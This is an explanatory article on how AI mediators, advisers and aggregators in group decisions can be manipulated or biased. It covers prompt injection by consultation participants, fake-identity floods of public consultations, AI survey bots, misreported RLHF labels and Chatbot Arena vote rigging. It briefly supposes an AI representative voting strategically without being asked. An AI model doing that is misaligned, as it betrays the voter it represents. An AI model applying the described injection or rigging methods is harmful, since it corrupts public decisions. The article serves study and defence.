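# Manipulation and Bias in Collective Judgments That AI Aggregates or Advises

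## How AI enters a group's judgment, and who can manipulate it

A collective judgment is a single answer, ranking, statement or decision that stands for a group, such as a jury's verdict, an election result, a coffee maker's star rating or the closing statement of a citizens' assembly. To reach one, a group needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual inputs into one output. Examples include counting votes and taking the mean or median of people's estimates.

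AI now does some of this work, and manipulation or bias can distort the result. Manipulation occurs when a participant, an outsider or whoever runs the system deliberately moves the output away from what the members' sincere inputs would have produced. Bias is a systematic shift that the AI causes without anyone attacking it.

### Four roles for an AI

Amazon's star ratings are an everyday example of AI aggregation. Amazon calculates them with models instead of a simple average, taking into account how recent each review is and whether the reviewer bought the product. Other aggregators learn their weights from the ratings themselves, as Community Notes does to choose which reader-written corrections to show on the social network X. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also aggregate by summarizing many written opinions in one paragraph.

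Suppose a work team is choosing a supplier in a group chat, and a chatbot asks quiet members for their views and periodically sums up the discussion. The chatbot is a facilitator, which guides a live discussion but has no vote. A mediator is a similar role that drafts wording for people who disagree, as the Habermas Machine does when it writes consensus statements for small groups. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) lists moderation and debating as further roles of this kind. In the debating role, the system writes its own counterarguments to make dissent seem more normal.

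An AI adviser talks to one member of a group at a time. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through a midterm ballot with ChatGPT. This is still uncommon. In Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 adults, 8% said they were using chatbots for election information, and 40% of that group wanted suggestions on how to vote, which comes to about 3% of all adults. An adviser can affect the result only by influencing people before they vote, so an audit of the ballots will not detect its influence.

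Finally, an AI can be a member of the group, with a judgment that counts alongside the others. For example, a hospital that wants two readings of every scan might have an AI supply one. An AI can also act as a representative, deliberating in a person's place. *Habermolt* (2026) explores this because even with a fast AI mediator, people still have to read, write and return as the discussion continues. However, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cautions that adding AI to a group does not always make it more diverse, so an extra AI member may not add a new point of view.

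This four-way division is coarse. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) drew 17 patterns of human and AI roles from 113 papers. They then applied the patterns to real clinical cases and found that the choice of role can change both the model's output and the decision. So we learn little about a group's decision from knowing that it used AI unless we also know the AI's role.

### From opinions to an answer

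Whatever the AI's role, a collective judgment goes through five stages. Someone decides whose input counts, those people report something, a rule combines their reports, the process produces a text or number, and people respond to it.

Polis is an open-source consultation platform that governments from Taiwan to Finland have used. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements and may add their own, and the software sorts the voters into opinion groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed about 6.5 million votes from 119 Polis conversations.

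The convener, whoever runs the consultation, decides who hears about it and whether participants have to log in. Conveners also shape what people can report. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements, and in 59 of the 115 conversations with a known approval policy, participants' statements appeared only after the convener approved them. Participants aren't told whether their statements were approved. If the convener rejects a statement after people have voted on it, the software leaves those votes out when it groups participants.

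The developer's choices are harder to see. Polis picks each participant's next statement at random, with weights that favour statements people agree with. One factor in the weight is $(A+1)/(S+2)$, where $A$ is the number of agreements and $S$ the number of responses, and the software squares the result. After ten responses, this factor is 11/12 for a statement with ten agreements and 1/12 for one with ten disagreements. With squaring, the first statement is 121 times as likely to be picked as the second, if they are otherwise alike. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same chance.

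The software then looks for between two and five groups, starting each update from its previous answer. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes without that carry-over, the number of groups stayed the same in only 70 of 112 conversations. Where the two counts differ, neither is necessarily right. Press reports and research papers routinely lead with the number of groups as a finding about the public, but that number depends partly on the software.

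### Who attacks, and with what

Everything described above can happen without an attacker. To study deliberate manipulation, researchers write down an attack model, which states who the attacker is, what they can access, what they know and what they want. The attacker may want to promote a view, suppress one, block any agreement, or discredit the process so that nobody trusts the result.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Likely goal | Stage reached |
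|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participant | One account, with the same ballot or text box as everyone else | Own opinion, perhaps a guess at how others will vote | Promote, suppress or block agreement | Reports; with prompt injection, also the combining and the output text |
| Coordinated minority | Many genuine accounts | Each other's plans; the scoring rule, if it is public | Promote, suppress or block agreement | Reports, and through them the combining |
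| Outsider with fake identities | Whatever an open sign-up page allows | What the public can see, plus feedback from earlier attempts | Any of the four | Who counts, then everything after it |
| Operator or developer | Invitations, settings, code, model | Nearly everything, often including individual reports | Mostly promote or suppress, without anyone noticing | All five |
| No attacker | None | None | None; a design choice, a bug or the model's training shifts the result | Any |

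An ordinary participant used to be the weakest attacker, with one ballot among many. Language models have changed that because they are vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text written so that a model reading it will follow it as an instruction. The model receives the operator's instructions and the participants' opinions together as ordinary language, and may fail to distinguish them. One participant out of five can therefore try to dictate the whole group's statement.

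Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, separates attacks that need only a user's access from those that need more, such as poisoning a model's training data. An operator can lock down the training data but has to let in participants' text, because the consultation consists of what they write. The injections in that study are designed to amplify one view, erase others or pull the statement off topic, and one family pushes the model to declare that no consensus exists.

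*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) sorts prompt injections along nine dimensions and argues that one cannot tell an injection from a legitimate request without knowing what the user intended. This test is hard to apply to a group, whose members may intend different things. If a participant writes "The statement must mention rents", that could be a sincere demand or an attempt to steer the AI.

A fake-identity attack, or Sybil attack, is simpler. One actor takes part under many identities to be counted many times, which works when a system can't check who is behind an account. Majority voting is the textbook target, since an attacker who can create identities freely can outnumber the honest voters. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) calls this trivial. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes one defense, which is to require a supermajority for any change to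 the status quo, with the required size depending on the share of fakes. This makes legitimate changes harder to pass, but genuine voters can still make them as long as fakes are no more than a third of the electorate.

AI makes fake identities cheaper and more convincing. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect a single adversary to be able to run thousands of AI personas that vary their tone, remember past conversations and fake a consensus across communities. Much of this is a forecast, which the paper presents as conditional. The paper also cites Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which predated generative AI. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that some attackers may welcome exposure, because news of fake voices makes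 people doubt the real ones. An attacker who wants to discredit a consultation may therefore benefit from being caught.

### Where persuasion ends

A campaigner who changes the minds of forty assembly members before a vote has shifted the result substantially. If the arguments were honest, this is persuasion. The members' sincere views changed, and the result changed with them. But sincerity alone doesn't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, because a member who has been tricked or worn down also votes sincerely.

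Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from persuasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), one family of theories treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden. But a teenager who nags for a phone does so openly. Other theories define manipulation as trickery, which excludes nagging and most peer pressure, or as pressure, which excludes a con artist's tricks. Defining it as either trickery or pressure covers these cases but does not explain what they have in common.

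The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that many AI researchers also distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion in principle but disagree about how to do so in practice. Measuring manipulation requires a working definition, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason.

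The word "deliberately" is hard to apply when the influence comes from a machine. In the example of Johnson's ballot, ChatGPT reported much more about one Senate candidate's record on immigration than about the other's, and said this was because there was little public material on the second. If that was true, the lopsided answer was accurate. If the model's training had favoured one party's sources, the same answer would be bias, and if someone at the developer had arranged the gap, it would be manipulation. The voter would see identical text in all three cases. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to evaluate influence that has no identifiable human intention behind it. Under the definitions used here, such influence counts as bias, but that label doesn't settle how to evaluate it.

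Somebody has to write a consultation's first statements and choose their order, but that doesn't excuse a convener or developer who makes those choices in order to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about "nudges" with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but one who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door is still at fault. Vote records alone will rarely show whether a convener framed a consultation to get a particular result.

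### Why groups can be right, and how that fails

One reason to consult a group is that it can be more accurate than its members. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed how this can happen when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter independently has the same probability $p$, above one half, of being right, then the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties).

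With $p = 0.6$, three voters produce a correct majority 65% of the time and eleven do so 75% of the time. For 101 voters the figure is about 98%:

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98$$

On average 60.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about five. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average.

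The theorem only covers questions that have a correct answer. What the voting age should be is not such a question, at least not in the same sense, so the best available test of a consensus statement on it is whether the statement matches what the members sincerely think.

A reliable group can also look unreliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. Anyone who wants to discredit such a panel can often cite this dissent.

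*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the theorem, and independence is the most fragile of them. Secret ballots do not guarantee it. Voters who never influence each other still share evidence and ways of thinking, so they tend to be right or wrong together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. A chatbot that many voters consult is another shared source, and it could cause correlated errors, in which several voters make mistakes on the same questions.

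Karge uses a standard model of such a source, an "opinion leader" whom each voter follows with probability $\pi$, relying on their own judgment otherwise. If that judgment is right 60% of the time, the guarantee for large groups no longer holds once $\pi$ reaches one sixth. Above that value, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right whenever the leader is wrong.

Voter competence can also fail. If misleading material lowers every voter's accuracy from 60% to 48%, a majority of the 101 voters is right only about 34% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further.

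Hardly anyone states the assumption that each vote comes from a different person. If twenty fake voters join the 101 and all back the wrong answer, the correct answer needs 61 of the 121 votes. The genuine voters, each right 60% of the time, supply 60.6 on average, so the group's chance of being right falls from 98% to about 50%.

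## Fake participants in public consultations

Anyone can answer a typical public consultation, which makes it an easy target for a fake-identity attack. In late 2023, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care consulted the public on phasing out smoking and curbing youth vaping, and received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), automated programs submitted 90,835 of these, or 76%, so officials analysed only the other 27,921.

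Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published an investigation of the episode in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The University of Bath presents their paper as the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference on a large scale (*Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation*, 2026).

### What gave the UK responses away

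The consultation form had 71 questions and 27 boxes for written comments, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of how tobacco and nicotine companies argued about the policy. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the suspect responses answered just three questions, and none included a written comment. Over 99.9% disagreed with restricting disposable vapes. They also gave social media as the place where they had heard about the consultation.

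Officials looked for data that a person filling in the form by hand could not have produced. An online form normally takes people through its pages in a set order, but a program can send answers straight to the server. The department has not disclosed which inconsistencies it found, but a hypothetical example is a response that skipped the form's mandatory question about links to the tobacco industry. The department did disclose that many responses were copies of each other and arrived in rapid succession from a few IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

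Nothing in the published evidence points to AI, although the Guardian called the senders AI bots. A short script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times. A language model would have been useful for filling in the comment boxes, but these were left empty. Maani and Gilmore write only of bots and automated responses and don't say what technology produced them. Someone may have asked a chatbot to write the script, but the responses wouldn't show that.

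Nobody outside the department has been able to check its classification. The department refused the researchers' first request, for all the responses, because of the cost. It then withheld the metadata under exemptions for national security and law enforcement, and eventually released only the content of the suspect responses. The department had a stake in the result, because it was promoting the policy that those responses opposed. A convener who can discard three quarters of the responses using a secret test could also use that test to manipulate the result.

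The department has strong evidence that software sent the responses, but slightly weaker evidence that no real people were behind them. A campaign website that let supporters click once, then forwarded their answers from its own server, might leave similar traces. But the organisers of such a campaign would probably have protested when the government threw out 90,000 of their supporters' answers.

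### What the fakes would have done to the count

Among valid respondents who answered the question about restricting disposable vapes, 79.6% agreed, 18% disagreed and 2.4% didn't know. Suppose that all 27,921 valid respondents answered it, and count every fraudulent response as opposition. Support then falls to

$$\frac{0.796\times 27{,}921}{118{,}756}\approx\frac{22{,}225}{118{,}756}\approx 18.7\%$$

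Maani and Gilmore calculate that 81.3% would have appeared to disagree. That figure fits only if "don't know" counts as disagreement; otherwise it is 80.7%. The assumption that everyone answered matters more. Answering was optional, so support would have been at most 19%, and about 11% if only half of the valid respondents had answered this question.

The attacker sent far more responses than necessary. On the same assumption, genuine supporters outnumbered genuine opponents by about 17,200, so about 17,200 fakes would have produced a tie. Other questions were much closer. Asked whether specialist vape shops should be exempt from display restrictions, 48.5% of respondents said yes and 46.1% said no, a gap of roughly 670 people. An attacker who spread 700 fake responses over eight weeks, with varied answers to the other questions, might have reversed that result without anyone noticing. The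 department describes the 90,835 responses as "unambiguously" automated, so an unknown number of doubtful cases may remain among the 27,921.

Even without fake responses, the count would not have measured public opinion, because respondents chose whether to take part. The policy was meant to protect children from vaping, but only 248 of the individuals who responded to the department were aged 13 to 17. That is less than 1%, compared with nearly 6% of the population according to the UK government.

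The department excluded the suspect responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. Nobody has established who sent the responses or whether they had a commercial sponsor. Maani and Gilmore point out that the pattern fits the tobacco industry's past use of mass campaigns, citing an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging in which all but 2,444 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. But among respondents to the 2023 consultation who declared links to the tobacco industry and answered the question, 64% favoured restrictions on disposable vapes. The form had no question about links to the vaping industry.

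### Messages from real people, with or without their knowledge

An attacker can also use real people's names. In 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, received over 20,000 messages opposing proposed rules on gas appliances. The messages came through CiviClick, a company that runs software for advocacy campaigns. The district's board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

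The district contacted 172 of the apparent senders to check whether they had sent the messages. Five replied, and three said they had not. CiviClick denies the allegation against it.

Each of the three denials suggests that somebody used a person's name without permission, but together they are very weak evidence of how often this happened. If the five people who replied were a random sample of all the senders, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of unauthorised messages would run from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone who learns that a stranger has used their name may have more reason to reply than someone who did send the message. On the other hand, an invented person with a dead email address can't answer, so the 167 senders who didn't reply could include many fakes or none.

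There is also no proof that the messages changed the vote. If one member of the majority had switched sides, the board would have tied at 6 to 6, and two switches would have passed the rules. In a vote this close, 20,000 messages could plausibly have mattered, but members could also have opposed the rules for other reasons, such as the cost to households. Proving that fake messages decided the vote would require evidence that enough of the messages were fake and that they persuaded members who would otherwise have voted yes.

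In one European Union dispute, people apparently did agree to take part. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) reports that an investigation by the Dutch outlets Pointer and NOS concluded that AI had generated about 30% of the responses to a European Commission consultation on stricter tobacco laws. Philip Morris says it was helping people to participate. According to DutchNews.nl's *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, the company also said that it had used standard AI settings to make the texts readable and had not steered them in any direction. A group of Dutch lung specialists objected that the AI tool helped only people who wanted to argue against the rules.

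The anti-smoking campaign group Génération Sans Tabac calls this a massive manipulation in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, but that description needs some qualification. If a smoker opposes a rule and a chatbot puts that opposition into good prose, the response is sincere, and a convener who deleted it would be silencing a real person. The tool may still distort the consultation, because it makes participation easier for one side and makes a coordinated campaign look like thousands of people writing independently. If it also added arguments that the users did not hold, their responses were not fully sincere. Finding out how much this happened would require comparing what people typed with what the tool sent.

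### What AI adds

None of these cases required very capable AI. The script behind the UK flood was extremely simple, and the department caught it because it was clumsy. AI's main contribution so far may be to remove that clumsiness.

Researchers who run online surveys have seen part of this change. *Attack of the bots* describes a survey that received 13 apparently genuine responses in six months. After someone posted the link on social media in February 2023, over 500 arrived in one hour, and the total reached 4,709. The likely bots often contradicted themselves, and 24 of them gave identical answers to a question about how using dating apps made them feel. But *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions*, which covers a survey about a hangar fire in Tustin, California, reports that suspected bots wrote sensible comments, so the researchers could no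 longer use nonsense answers to find them. They relied on other signs, such as surges at odd hours, very fast completion and similar email addresses.

Chappell says in *What the bot* that AI-powered bots also posed as people in the survey for Perth 2050, a report on the future of the Australian city.

Checking the content of answers now provides little protection against fake participants. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that took surveys in the character of an assigned person. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are questions designed to catch bots and people who aren't reading. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Those numbers are small because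 the polls were close. Reversing the result on a question like the UK one, where support stood at 80%, would take many more fake responses.

The AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues expect in a 2026 *Science* article could make a view seem more widely held than it is, as well as cast fake votes. People reasonably treat agreement among many independent strangers as evidence that a view is common, and perhaps that it is right. Someone who met the same view in five communities would think that five people had reached it separately, even if one operator ran all five personas.

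If that worked, the attacker would not need to submit anything to a consultation. Some real people would change their minds and respond under their own names, while others would keep quiet because they thought they were outnumbered. No check on the responses could detect this, because every respondent would be genuine.

That last step is the least certain part of the argument. Language models can already write as many distinct personas as anyone wants, and Westwood's respondent stayed in character through a survey. But it is still a forecast that thousands of them could coordinate for months without the platforms noticing, and that people would then change their views. Schroeder and colleagues base their argument on what these separate abilities make possible, and do not document a swarm that changed a public decision. The three consultation cases don't provide that evidence either, since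 none involved fake people making friends or arguing with anyone.

### Keeping fakes out, and who else stays out

According to Bot Mutiny, Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos pointed out that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. Conveners therefore have to consider whom each defence would exclude as well as what it would cost.

| Defence | Cost to the convener | Real people it may exclude |
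|---|---|---|
| Metadata checks | Low | People who share a connection or use privacy tools |
| Follow-up sampling | Staff time, rising steeply if few people reply | Almost nobody, unless silence counts against the sender |
| Identity documents | Moderate, plus the duty to protect the data | People without papers, and those who can't safely give their names |
| Personhood proofs | High to set up, low for each use | People who can't or won't enrol |
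| Random selection | High for each participant | Everyone who isn't drawn, including people with special knowledge |
| Weighing arguments | High by hand, much lower with AI | People who only tick boxes or struggle to write |

Metadata checks worked against the UK flood because the sender made no effort to hide it. A careful attacker can route responses through many connections and have a program fill in the form at human speed. If the convener tightens the filter, it will start to flag genuine responses, such as those from residents of a student hall, who may all share one IP address. Maani and Gilmore recommend stronger screening but acknowledge that limiting responses per IP address, or adding puzzles meant to block bots, does not remove the motive for these campaigns.

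Follow-up sampling deals with a different weakness, since an attacker can fake a name more easily than the answer its owner will give when someone calls. If 5% of responses are fake, a random sample of 59 that the convener can fully verify has a 95% chance of including at least one:

$$1-0.95^{59}\approx 0.95$$

Verification is difficult. At the South Coast's reply rate of about 3%, getting 59 replies would require contacting roughly 2,000 participants, and those who replied would still not be a random sample. The method would work better if the form asked participants in advance for permission to contact them and told them how to confirm their response. But an attacker could then set up email accounts that confirm automatically, so phone calls or letters would be safer, though more expensive.

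Requiring identity documents makes it much harder to invent participants in bulk, but it also changes what people are willing to say. A nurse might criticise a hospital anonymously but not under a verified name, even if the convener promises to keep it private. The UK consultation accepted responses from 13-year-olds, many of whom have no identity document of their own.

A personhood proof tries to avoid this by letting people show a consultation that they are unique people without revealing who they are. A trusted issuer checks each person once and gives them a single digital credential. The holder can then use cryptography to prove that they have a credential and have not already used it in that consultation. Someone would need 90,835 credentials to repeat the UK attack against such a system. They could buy or borrow some from real people, so the protection depends on how hard credentials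 are to transfer and how carefully the issuer checks for duplicates.

Neither kind of proof would have settled the EU dispute, because the people using Philip Morris's tool could have proved that they existed and then submitted the same AI-written text. Both kinds also leave genuine account holders free to coordinate, as they can when rating Community Notes.

In random selection, the convener draws names or addresses from a list and invites only those people, so an outsider cannot get in by signing up many times. A thousand randomly chosen respondents would give a margin of error of about three percentage points if everyone invited took part. Many decline, and the convener then has to correct for the differences between them and those who accept. The method also fails if the "random sample" comes from an online panel that anyone can join, because an AI respondent like Westwood's could join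 too.

A more basic drawback of random sampling is that it can miss people who know things the government doesn't. Governments consult partly to learn from such people, but a random sample of a thousand adults may not include any vape shop owners or addiction specialists. A government could let anyone submit evidence and arguments, and use a separate random sample to estimate how many people support the policy. Fake participants could still waste officials' time with their submissions, but they would no longer change the reported level of support.

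That arrangement depends on officials weighing the arguments instead of counting them, which is expensive. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a UK government page, says manual analysis takes months and costs up to £100,000 per consultation. It promotes Consult, an AI tool that initial testing suggested would be 400 times cheaper, which would reduce a £100,000 cost to £250.

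Officials often count how many times an argument appears in consultation responses, although repeating an argument adds nothing to its merits. For the UK vaping consultation, they sorted written responses into themes and measured the strength of a theme among organisations by how many times it came up. An attacker could use a language model to raise such a count by making one argument in thousands of different wordings, which a search for duplicates would miss. Officials would have to judge whether an argument is sound and whether it contains anything new, and an AI reader may not judge either reliably.

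## Misreported preferences and the rules that limit their effect

A real person with one verified account can still distort a result by misreporting their views. The aggregation rule determines how much they can distort it.

Suppose five people estimate how many weeks a repair will take, and answer 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16. The mean is 13, and so is the median, the middle answer when all five are in order. If the last person reports 100 instead of 16, the mean rises to 29.8 but the median stays at 13.

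A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of reports that an attacker must control to push the result as far as they like. For the mean, one report is enough, however large the group. For the median, the attacker needs three reports out of five, or about half in a large group. An attacker who controls fewer can still move the median, but only within the range of the honest answers. For example, if the people who would have said 10 and 12 both report 100, the median rises to 16.

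A rule can have a high breakdown point and still let people gain from small lies. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting. Suppose each of the five wants the group's figure to be as close as possible to their own. Under the mean, the person who thinks 16 can report 31 and get exactly 16. Under the median, that person can't gain, because any report above 13 leaves the result unchanged and any report below 13 moves it further from 16. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the people who think 10 and 12, and the person who thinks 13 already has the result they want.

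This argument assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has a favourite value and likes a result less the further it is from that value in either direction. Some people's preferences don't fit this pattern. A parent might most want a high budget for the local school but prefer a low budget to a medium one, because they would choose a private school in either case and would rather pay less tax. If one other voter wants a low budget and another wants a medium one, the parent's honest vote for a high budget produces the medium budget, their worst outcome, whereas a vote for the low budget would produce the low one.

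The median is also a weak defence against fake identities. In the repair example, two fake participants who report 100 move the median to 14, four move it to 16, and six move it to 100.

### Why some ranked votes reward lying

Unlike estimates, the options in most votes do not lie along a line. For those votes, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule meeting four conditions has at least one set of preferences under which some voter does better by misreporting. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions: the rule is deterministic, there are at least three options, each option wins under some set of ballots, and no voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins.

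The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the options. It does not apply to the median when preferences are single-peaked, because that condition excludes many rankings, or to a majority vote between two options, because the theorem requires at least three. It still applies to elections that software runs on people's behalf, such as the one the Habermas Machine simulates to choose among its draft statements.

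For example, three councillors might use the Borda count to decide what to build. With four options, it gives three points to a voter's first choice, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last.

| | Sincere ranking |
|---|---|
| First councillor | Library, pool, museum, car park |
| Second councillor | Museum, library, pool, car park |
| Third councillor | Pool, library, museum, car park |

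The library wins with 7 points, ahead of the pool with 6, the museum with 5 and the car park with none. But if the third councillor submits "pool, car park, museum, library", the library drops to 5 and the pool wins with 6. The lie works by moving the library, the pool's main rival, to last place and putting the car park, which has no chance of winning, second.

It is also risky. If all three councillors put the car park second and their favourite's strongest rival last, the car park wins with 6 points, although they all like it least.

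Some voting rules make it hard to compute which false ranking would help a voter. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a proof by Bartholdi and Orlin that this is true of the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest option round by round and transfers its ballots. But the proof covers only the worst case as the number of options grows. Five options allow only 120 rankings, and a computer can try them all. In larger elections, a manipulator needs only a method that works on the ballots actually cast, even if it would fail on others.

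Not knowing how others will vote is probably better protection. According to the same paper, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained over 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information, and found the Borda count comparatively easy to exploit and instant-runoff voting comparatively hard. A platform that publishes running totals reduces this protection.

Language models could soon cast ballots for people, so it matters whether they find lies that would get the voter a better result. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have built a benchmark of 600 small elections to test this, but they have published only its design and some simple baselines, with no results for language models. Each election has five voters, three to five options and one of five voting rules. The model receives a set of preferences, the other four ballots and the rule. A program checks every ballot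 the model could cast to determine whether any lie would produce a result that ranks higher in those preferences than the result of an honest ballot. Such a lie exists in half of the elections.

A voter who fills in valid ballots at random casts an insincere ballot that benefits them in 22% of the elections where one exists, so a model would have to do much better than that to show any skill. When an insincere ballot can't benefit the voter, random voting still produces one 93% of the time.

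It may be more useful to measure how often a model lies when nobody has asked it to win than whether it can find these lies, since a model that can run code could test all 120 rankings. The benchmark's four prompts make this possible, because one asks for a sincere vote and another only mentions that honest voting matters. An AI representative that voted strategically on its own initiative could manipulate an election on behalf of someone who would have voted honestly.

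### How one labeller can steer a model's training

People's preferences also shape language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Software fits a reward function to these choices, which can then score any answer. Further training makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that a labeller who privately scores two answers $r_0$ and $r_1$ picks the first with probability

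$$\frac{e^{r_0}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. The software therefore infers how strongly labellers feel from how consistently they choose. A labeller with a mild preference can exaggerate it by always choosing the same side.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers and two features of an answer, such as detail and warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features. Answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. One labeller values only detail and the other only warmth, so their average satisfaction is 1/2 with A and 3/8 with B. A method that maximises average satisfaction therefore picks A.

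Now the first labeller chooses as if they disliked warmth exactly as much as the other labeller likes it. The two reports about warmth cancel out, so the method decides on detail alone and picks B. The first labeller's satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the honest labeller's falls from 1/2 to 0.

A larger group doesn't necessarily dilute the effect of misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeller disagrees with all the others and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. The resulting model is almost worthless by the group's standards. This is a worst case under a method that estimates each labeller's preferences separately and then maximises the total. Pooling everyone's comparisons instead amounts to a Borda count, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes can also give labellers a reason to misreport.

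Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if no labeller can expect to get a model they like better by labelling according to false preferences, whatever the other labellers do. The definition compares whole patterns of labelling instead of single labels because even an honest labeller's choices are partly random.

They then prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method must in the worst case lose at least $(k-1)/k$ of the average satisfaction that the best model would provide. That is 80% with five labellers and 99% with a hundred, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the loss. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method has to behave either like a dictatorship of one labeller, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or like a choice between two answers fixed in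 advance, which may both be useless. The loss would be much smaller if the labellers broadly agreed.

To avoid the worst case, the same paper restricts the problem so that a median can work, building on a 1980 result by Hervé Moulin. Its algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first estimates how much each labeller values each feature by finding the weights that make that person's actual choices most probable (the maximum likelihood estimates, or MLEs). Because these estimates are uncertain, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible weights for every labeller. For every combination of plausible weights, it takes the median across labellers, one feature at a time. It then scores each candidate model by the least favourable of those medians and picks the model with the best score.

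The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, a lie can gain at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The loss in quality is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first term shrinks as the number of labellers increases, but the second grows. A developer who doubled the number of labellers would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term constant.

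These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Each labeller's satisfaction has to be a weighted sum of known features, and each labeller's comparisons have to cover the whole range of models that training could produce. Training must also be able to adjust every feature independently of the others. This last assumption matters most because it breaks one complicated choice into separate choices, each along a line, where a median is strategyproof. Real features often conflict, since an answer can't become much shorter and much more detailed at once, and nobody has a complete list of the features that make an answer good.

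*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to exaggeration. If each labeller always gives the same answer to a given comparison, labellers can lie about which side they prefer but not about how strongly, and ordinary RLHF then approaches a strategyproof rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews another option, paying labellers in a way that makes honesty profitable, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. All of this work concerns how labellers could misreport their preferences, not how often they try to, and many labellers have little personal stake in the model they are training.

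### Rigging Chatbot Arena

AI developers, by contrast, have a stake in leaderboards because they use high rankings to market their models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena then converts the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry fit.

The simplest way to cheat is to vote for your own model whenever it appears, but the site had over 190 models, so each appeared in only about 1% of contests. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to rig the other contests too. The software calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models also affects the standing of the rest. If a rival ranks just above the attacker's model, the attacker can vote for another model over that rival,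 which lowers the rival's score and may let the attacker's model overtake it. The third councillor used the car park in much the same way.

Min and colleagues tested this offline, on about 1.7 million historical votes for 129 models. They report that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's rank, although their main experiments add 20,000, a little over 1% of the total. With that many votes and perfect knowledge of which models were answering, rigging only the contests that included the target model raised it by about four places on average, while rigging every contest raised it by about ten. The target gained five or six places even when it never appeared in the new contests.

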